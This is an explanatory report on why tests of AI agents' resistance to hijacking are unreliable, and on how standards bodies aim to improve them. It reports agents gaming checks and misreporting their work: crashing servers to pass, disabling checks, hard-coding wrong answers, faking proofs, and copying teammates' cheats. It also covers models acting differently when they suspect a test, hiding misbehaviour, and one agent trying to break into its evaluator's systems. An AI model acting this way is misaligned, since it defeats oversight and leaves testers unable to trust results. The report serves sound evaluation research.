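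A run of 100 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would mean about 30 failures in 1,000 comparable tasks, though the true number might be zero. To lower the upper bound to one failure in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

Whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. Thirty badly worded replies would be a nuisance for the firm, but paying thieves thirty times might put it out of business. The result also applies only to tasks like the ones tested, and a real attacker can choose something the tester left out.

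### When trials are not independent

The 3% bound depends on having 100 separate trials. If the tester wrote ten versions of each of ten messages, and the differences in wording had no effect on the assistant, she would have only ten trials, and the upper bound would rise to 26%.

This happens easily, because people who find an attack that works tend to reuse it. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks may hide one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the competition data, but near-copies remained. For example, one person made 63 successful attacks from a single template that presented the situation as a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

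Near-copies also make results look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use software tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as an independent trial. If a few skilled people account for many of the successes, which the researchers say is possible, another competition with different entrants could easily produce a rate outside that interval. NIST argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results, which would at least make such an assumption visible.

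Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find a message that hijacks Opus 4.5, but that message is then likely to work far more often when sent again. If a firm's assistant faces the same attacker every week, 0.5% will soon be too low a figure to use in the formula.

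The same applies across firms. Suppose a software company supplies 1,000 builders with an email assistant that uses the same model and harness for all of them. After months with no hijackings, somebody could write one email that hijacks all 1,000 assistants in a morning. A 3% failure rate may therefore not result in about 30 hijacked assistants spread over the year.

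## Why agent evaluations do not yet show that an agent is secure

The six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance, including the Australian Signals Directorate, give three reasons for distrusting current evaluations of agent security. Small changes of wording can alter the results, the results vary from one scenario to another, and the tests only partly reflect the conditions in which organisations use agents. The agencies write that these defects make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They give no figures, but studies from 2025 and 2026 provide some. These studies also describe faults in the tests, and agents that recognise a test or cheat on it.

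### Small changes of wording

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, in which a general assistant searches the web and works with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a simulated airline. The researchers used another model to reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They divided each agent's success rate on the reworded tasks by its rate on the originals.

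Rewording hurt some models much more than others, and the newest were generally a little less sensitive to it. The agencies are therefore right about wording, at least for many models. But most of the models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the data format, so an agent that is sensitive to wording may still recover from a tool failure.

Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks. Attackers pick their words to make an agent fail, and defences look much weaker against attackers who adapt to them.

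### Different results from the same test

An agent's results can vary between runs even when the task's wording stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where its developer allowed this. They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0 if half succeed.

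Average consistency was low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. But a high consistency score does not by itself mean that an agent is secure, since an email assistant that forwarded the firm's bank details in all five runs would score a perfect 1.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5, which operates a computer through its screen, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a tester who ran each of those tasks once could have recorded either result.

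### Different scenarios and harnesses

In the public hijacking competition, Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to hijack in some scenarios than in others. This variation is a real property of the agent, so a test that showed it to be equally easy to hijack in every scenario would be wrong.

Results also vary with the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. On a benchmark of website tasks run with two harnesses, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A buyer who compared models in only one of these harnesses might choose the wrong model for a system that used the other.

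Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also tended to beat a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on a set of scientific computing tasks and 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks. A developer who tunes a harness for a benchmark can therefore advertise a score that customers with a different harness won't get. Settings also affect scores, but less predictably. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy.

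These scores measure capability, but hijacking results have the same weakness, because the harness determines which tools an attacker can reach through the agent. A tester can avoid most of this problem by testing the exact product the firm will use. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace models without notice, so the result may still go out of date.

### How well tests predict real use

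Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, conclude that no single agent benchmark covers more than four or five of the dimensions that matter in deployment. They want evaluators to check predictive validity, which is how closely an agent's rank on the tasks in a test matches its rank on tasks outside it. If three email assistants came first, second and third in a test, but third, first and second when firms used them, the test would be a poor guide to which one to buy.

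Some evaluations do predict what happens after release. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models:

1. Researchers take past conversations between users and an existing model.
2. They remove the old model's reply and have the new, unreleased model write one instead.
3. They count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and use those rates as a forecast.
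4. After release, they measure the same rates in real use and compare.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations. A companion post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, gives results for GPT-5.4. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

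The evidence on exact rates is weaker. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts were closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 categories with large changes. If the two methods were equally good, the forecasts would be closer in at least 8 of 11 categories about one time in nine by chance.

Outside testers don't have a developer's private records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined whether published conversations could replace those records. Carroll reports that forecasts based on public data were still informative.

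This is the best evidence that a buyer can learn something about ordinary use from a test, but it doesn't carry over easily to attacks on agents. A firm's old mail may contain no poisoned messages, and future attackers won't copy old messages. Replay also gets harder once an agent acts. If the new assistant offers the timber merchant a different delivery date, the merchant's old reply no longer fits, and someone has to invent the rest of the exchange.

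### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

Some tests give wrong results because their builders made mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the tester wants to measure, and a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty scoring in seven.

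τ-bench, for example, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program checked only that the agent had made no change, so an agent that did nothing passed. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a real agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics chips, overstated their success by 31 percentage points because its checks tried too few kinds of input.

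Attack tests are especially prone to the error in τ-bench, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. If the building firm's assistant lost its connection to the mailbox just before a poisoned message arrived, a careless scoring program would record a successful defence. Such breakdowns are common in tests. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in about 40% of the tasks they failed. A tester should therefore count an attack as resisted only if the assistant read the message and answered the supplier's question.

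A score can also hide how bad a failure was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task.

People can repair these faults once they know about them. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and used it to reduce the overestimate in a hacking benchmark called CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

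### Cheating on a test

CAISI defines cheating as an agent exploiting a gap between what a test task is meant to measure and how the tester built the task. In "solution contamination", the agent gets hold of the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough online. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. An agent can cheat under this definition without intending to deceive.

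An agent that can run code or search the web has many more ways than a chatbot to get round a task, which makes it harder to test. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for such workarounds. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the agent had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. The figures were much lower on a second hacking benchmark and on a set of programming tasks, where agents had looked up newer versions of the code or disabled the checks on their own work.

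CAISI counted only successful cheating. Attempts are more common, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows for hacking tests. AISI counts any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

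Testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They did not always mention it in their written reasoning either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Cheating can change a headline result beyond recognition. METR, the testing organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

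| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the runs left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data.

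When an agent cheats in a security test, the run is a poor measure of its skill but useful evidence of how it behaves, and testers lose that evidence if they simply delete the run. An agent that crashes a server to pass a test may also exceed its limits when a real job proves difficult. OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs when they looked for test answers on Hugging Face's servers.

### How cheating spreads between agents

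An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat when it is among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

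In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". The results for gpt-5.6-luna varied enormously with what the record contained:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose record was still empty | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
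| After an AI reviewer had checked a teammate's cheat and almost always rejected it | 34% |

Vaid traced the rise from 7% to 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Adding a sentence is a larger change than substituting a synonym, but the result supports the agencies' concern about wording, here in a test of whether agents would break a rule.

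The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

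Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This doesn't show that Claude models in general resist bad examples, because Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

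These experiments put agents under unusual pressure because no honest solution could pass, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group that found its own cheat while working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs when they searched the library for good technique, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

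The message board in the OpenAI incident looks like a third case, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread through the board. Agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted such agents more than it led others to cheat.

Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. The building firm can ignore this while it has only one assistant. If it adds a payments agent and both agents keep a shared log of completed jobs, testing each agent alone would miss any bad behavior that one picks up from the other through the log.

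### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It might behave well because it expects to be checked, or take a harmful action because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about each record, such as whether the requester had a genuine need or wanted to see how the AI would respond. They then averaged each model's answers into a score for how much the record looked like a test.

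The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, because a direct question makes them look for signs of a test. The limit also depends on the models answering honestly. The models seemed to rely partly on irrelevant clues. For example, records of real work by Claude models looked less like tests to every judging model than records of real work by other companies' models did.

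A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, looked in the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. These signs appeared in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model went on controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes with these signs. It acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of its other episodes.

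That comparison alone does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. The most obvious hazards may look like tests and also be easier to handle. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then wrote that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are more convincing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, or removed them, and found that this changed how often the model acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave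 in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

Other results suggest that awareness of being tested has little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that wrote about being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Overall, the evidence suggests that awareness changes some models' behaviour in some tests, by an amount nobody can yet predict. That is enough to affect evaluations. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

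Models may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting the times they write that they suspect one gives only a minimum for how often they recognise tests. Replaying conversations from real users helps with this problem. In OpenAI's simulations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

Most of this research concerns what a model does without an attacker's influence. It is less clear how much a model's resistance to hijacking changes when it detects signs of a test, though it may well check an email from a stranger more carefully then than in ordinary use.

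### Realism against safety

Testers who want an agent to behave as it would at work have good reason to give it real websites, accounts and people to write to. But those people have not agreed to take part, and AISI's and OpenAI's agents both harmed or endangered outsiders during tests last summer.

A mistake in a test can make it more dangerous to run. In a separate case, AISI accidentally set a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against systems with weaker security.

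A closed test protects outsiders but can mislead the tester. Suppose she copies the building firm's mailbox onto an isolated machine and fills it with invented suppliers. The assistant may notice that none of the suppliers' websites load, which could reveal that it is being tested. The copy may also lack a route an attacker could use, such as a shared document on somebody else's server. Some conduct also appears only when an agent can contact other people. In AISI's July incident, an agent invented identities to put pressure on a software maintainer. A test with no maintainer to write to would not have revealed this.

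Realism also makes results harder to compare. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to freeze the test environment and avoid live websites, because a site that changes between two tests can change the score. Internet access also lets agents look up answers, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on one benchmark.

As a compromise, testers can serve recorded copies of web pages, pay people to play the suppliers, or let an agent read the live internet through a proxy that blocks anything the agent tries to send. But a blocked message never gets a reply, so the tester cannot see what the agent would have done next. Even reading can do harm, because a request for a web page can carry data out or exploit a flaw in the site.

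### What better engineering can cure

| Problem | What testers can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks and scoring | Check that an agent that does nothing fails; read the records of runs | New tasks bring new faults |
| Results that change with wording or from run to run | Reword and repeat every task; report the spread as well as the average | An attacker can find wording that no tester tried |
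| Dependence on the harness | Test the product as the customer will use it, and again after each change | A supplier may change the model without notice |
| Cheating | Remove access to answers; keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach; review every run | A more capable agent may find new gaps and leave fewer signs |
| Evaluation awareness | Build tests from real work | A model may recognise a test without showing it |
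| Lack of realism | Use recorded websites, proxies and paid participants | Some conduct appears only when real outsiders can respond |

Addressing the first three problems mostly takes money and care. Running each task ten times in each of five wordings means 50 runs instead of one, which is expensive but straightforward. Reviewing the records by hand is harder, because agents work for hours and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. A tester can use another model to search the records, but that model will also make mistakes.

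Cheating and evaluation awareness are harder to fix permanently than a broken scoring rule because the agent's behavior depends on the test. An agent that looks for loopholes may find another after one is closed, and a better-disguised test may work only until a more capable model recognizes it as a test.

The agencies' phrase "nearly impossible" is therefore too strong for some parts of an agent system. The building firm's tester replaced the model with a script and checked whether the proxy held an outgoing message, so no model could cheat or recognise the test. She could repeat the check every week and trust the result for that route. The phrase is much closer to the truth for the claim buyers most want to hear, that the model itself will resist whatever an attacker sends.

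Better results on the same tests may not show that an agent is secure. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer of these faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether it behaves better or hides its faults better. METR says that telling the difference would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a firm buying an email assistant will not get.

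## How standards bodies are trying to improve agent evaluation

A firm that buys an email assistant has to rely largely on tests that others have run. Standards bodies and testing institutes are trying to make those tests good enough that a buyer can trust the results without repeating them. So far they have made more progress on testing models that answer questions than on testing agents under attack.

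### What a mature test method needs

A test method is mature when it meets four conditions:

1. Testers agree on what they are measuring, which means both the exact system and the property, such as resistance to poisoned emails from strangers.
2. A tester who repeats the test gets the same result, within a stated margin.
3. A different laboratory that follows the same method gets that result too.
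4. The result predicts what happens in use.

A method can meet the first three criteria and still be of little use. Ten laboratories could get identical results when they test how an agent handles attacks from 2024, but a buyer would learn little from those results about how the agent would handle next year's attacks.

### How laboratories validate cryptographic modules

The US government's scheme for validating cryptographic modules nearly meets the conditions. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) sets requirements for these modules, and federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules validated against it. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module,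 and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

The vendor must draw a boundary around the module and list the exact versions under test, so that it is clear what the certificate covers. Much of the testing can then compare outputs with known correct answers. For example, the Advanced Encryption Standard allows exactly one encrypted result for a given key and block of data. A laboratory can test thousands of cases this way, and a second laboratory should get identical results.

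A certificate is a weaker guide to security in use. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. OpenSSL had a validated module, but the bug was in code outside the module's boundary, so the servers were exposed even though the certificate was accurate. In 2017, researchers found that some Infineon chips generated keys an attacker could work out. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140 certificates.

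The scheme is also slow. Vendors have often waited more than a year for a certificate. A vendor that repairs a flaw may need another review, because the certificate covers particular versions. During that review, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. The standard's second edition came out in 2001, and the third followed eighteen years later.

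Agents are harder to certify, partly because nobody can list the correct response to every possible email. The building firm's assistant could use validated encryption throughout and still send the firm's bank details to a thief.

### Agreeing on what to measure

NIST's main document on testing method is AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results, for agent systems as well as language models.

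The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has built on that draft. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Singapore. The network's first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It tells them to define the "measurement construct", the specific ability they want to measure, before they choose a test.

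NAAIMES does not cover agent evaluations, attacks on safeguards or tests of what a model tends to do, which make up most of what the building firm would want to know about its assistant. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers evaluators to AI 800-2, METR and academic studies for the rest. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

The two documents also have a common origin. CAISI said in February that the network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. When NIST and the network recommend the same practice, a buyer isn't getting two independent opinions.

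NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment, in which each organisation decides what to measure. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Its scope includes agentic systems. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates US standards work, contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The building firm could use it to design a test that fits its own mailbox, but another builder would probably end up with a different test, and the two results would not be comparable. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

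A newer NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns people rather than agents. It covers uplift studies, which measure how much AI help improves what people can do. Researchers typically give one group an AI model and another ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well each group does the task. The consultation on the draft runs from 24 November to 22 February. An uplift study could show whether AI helps beginners write more convincing phishing emails, but not whether those emails would fool the assistant. The result could help the building firm's tester decide how skilled an attacker to imitate.

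ISO and IEC's first work on AI testing predates LLM agents. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, gives guidance on testing AI-based systems. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure classifiers. It can be exact because a classifier's output is either right or wrong, as when a spam filter sorts a message into a folder. The two organisations have since been developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and its work on red teaming is the part most relevant to hijacking.

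### Getting the same result twice

Much of NAAIMES's advice is about keeping records that let someone repeat a test. It advises evaluators to save complete logs, along with the model version, the provider that served the model, the version of the test code and every setting. The provider matters because two providers may run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators keep the items they use to adjust a test separate from those they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five items for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. A score on the tuning items will probably overstate how well the model does on new ones.

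Splitting a small test this way leaves few messages for the final run. If the building firm's tester started with 100 poisoned messages, she might have 22 left. If the assistant resisted all 22, its true failure rate could still be almost 13%, by the same calculation that gave 3% for 100 clean trials.

CAISI's report AI 800-3 offers a better way to state such uncertainty. It uses generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can estimate how able each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a simple version, if *p* is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly, then:

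log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *d*

Here *a* stands for the model's ability and *d* for how easy the question is. The analyst treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool and estimates accuracy on the whole pool. CAISI demonstrated this with 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks, none of which tests agents. The same approach could keep a tester from counting ten rewordings of one attack as ten separate attacks, if she recorded which messages were versions of the same attack.

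### When three institutes tested one model

The best evidence on agreement between laboratories comes from a small trial in late 2024, before the network had tested any agents. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores:

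| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, the scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, although the institutes had used similar prompts. The staff shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their programs extracted the final answer. A program that accepts only a bare number, for example, might mark "42 dollars" as wrong. After the corrections, the scores differed by no more than two points.

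The reading scores differed because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompt, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the three scores was a mistake, but a buyer who saw only one could have misjudged the model by almost ten points.

These were easy tests with definite answers, on a model that anyone could download. Three institutes testing an agent would also have to give it the same tools, permissions and simulated mailbox.

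### The joint tests of agents

The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the network's next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the third exercise's two strands.

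| | Data leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | UK |
| Ran the main tests | Singapore | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models behind the agents | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model | Two open models |
| Tasks | 156 per language, mostly adapted from public datasets, with some new ones from Kenya | 40 from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another called InterCode |
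| What varied | Nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu | Randomness, number of attempts, token limit, prompts and tools |
| Other contributions | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Korea translated tasks and judged results | Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse results |

In the strand on leaks and fraud, some users asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. Some requests were merely risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password. The agent passed if it behaved safely, but it could also fail by refusing an innocent request.

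The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. English results were slightly better overall, but not consistently across models or kinds of task. Each model had only one run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It attributed this to the models being less able to carry out the Farsi instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. If a standard used only the pass rate, the agents would score higher in Farsi because they were less capable in it.

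Judging the results was hard too. The testers disagreed about whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it counted as a leak. They also tried two LLMs as automatic judges, which disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In most languages, the LLM judges were more lenient than people. Some passed an agent that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, while people failed it for starting.

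That error rate is relevant to NIST's own research into agents, which also uses LLM judges. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated "probes" that use LLMs to check whether an agent's factual claims match trusted documents, and save each verdict in an audit trail. Their task is easier than that of the network's judges, because they compare a claim with a given text, but a buyer would still want to know how often people agree with their verdicts. The probes don't test an agent's resistance to attack.

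In the hacking strand, most of the settings made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million solved almost no extra tasks. When the researchers removed one of an agent's tools, it usually managed without it, for example by running Python from the command line. Repeating the tasks mattered more, because on about half the InterCode tasks the agent succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

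Faulty tasks were a bigger problem. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

The joint exercise provides little evidence of whether different laboratories would get similar results. Singapore ran all the main tests on leaks and fraud. France and Korea ran variations with other models, and France also tried a different prompt for the judges. Three institutes ran the hacking tests from a common baseline, but Seah and colleagues report scores by model and setting, not by institute.

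They also contradict themselves about how randomness affects the models. Their statistical analysis found that more randomness hurt Model E and did not affect Model F, but their recommendations swap the two names, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the swapped version. The recommendation still holds because it is to try several settings on each model first, but an evaluator who wanted to reuse the finding would have to check the data.

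### How Inspect helps others repeat a test

Inspect is an open-source program from the UK institute for writing and running evaluations. Each evaluation combines a set of tasks, the steps the model or agent goes through, and a scoring rule. The program sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and logs each run.

If the building firm's tester writes her hijacking test in Inspect, she can send another laboratory the poisoned messages, simulated mailbox, harness and scoring rule as code. The laboratory can then change only the model. If its result differs from hers, they can compare the two logs to see where the runs diverged. In the 2024 trial, by contrast, staff had to compare code and transcripts from two programs, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

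Tool sharing went further in the hacking strand. The UK institute suggested code to translate each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's format, and the testers used the American centre's version of Cybench.

However, laboratories that share code also share any errors in it. Every institute that ran the task with the misnamed file would have recorded the same unfair failures, and their agreement would have made the results look reliable. It is therefore worth having a second laboratory write at least part of an important test from scratch.

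### Unreleased test data and real use

NIST has a different remedy for models that have already seen the test answers, which is to test them on unreleased data. It launched a platform for this, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 24 July (NIST, 2026). Organisations contribute datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment. It plans to publish each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

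AITE began with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. The first three tests, which NIST describes as image analysis, concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and none involves an agent.

Keeping the data secret makes it harder for a developer to train on the test. It also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks like those Zhu and colleagues found in public benchmarks, so NIST will have to check the tasks carefully itself.

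Keeping test data secret does not make the results predict performance in real use. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's AITE results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though it hopes for some generalisation once the platform is much larger. To check whether hijacking tests predict real use, an evaluator would need to compare test scores with successful attacks on working agents, but firms have little incentive to disclose those attacks.

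| Work | Status in December 2026 | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmark practices | Draft; comments closed in March | Partly |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistical analysis | Published | Not directly; demonstrated on question-answering |
| NIST AI 200-2, customised assessments | Draft; comments closed in October | Yes, among many other systems |
| NIST draft on uplift | Open for comment | No; it concerns people using AI |
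| NIST's AITE platform | Initial phase | Not so far |
| NIST's evaluation probes | Research | Yes, but only their factual claims |
| NAAIMES guidance | Published in July | No, though some practices carry over |
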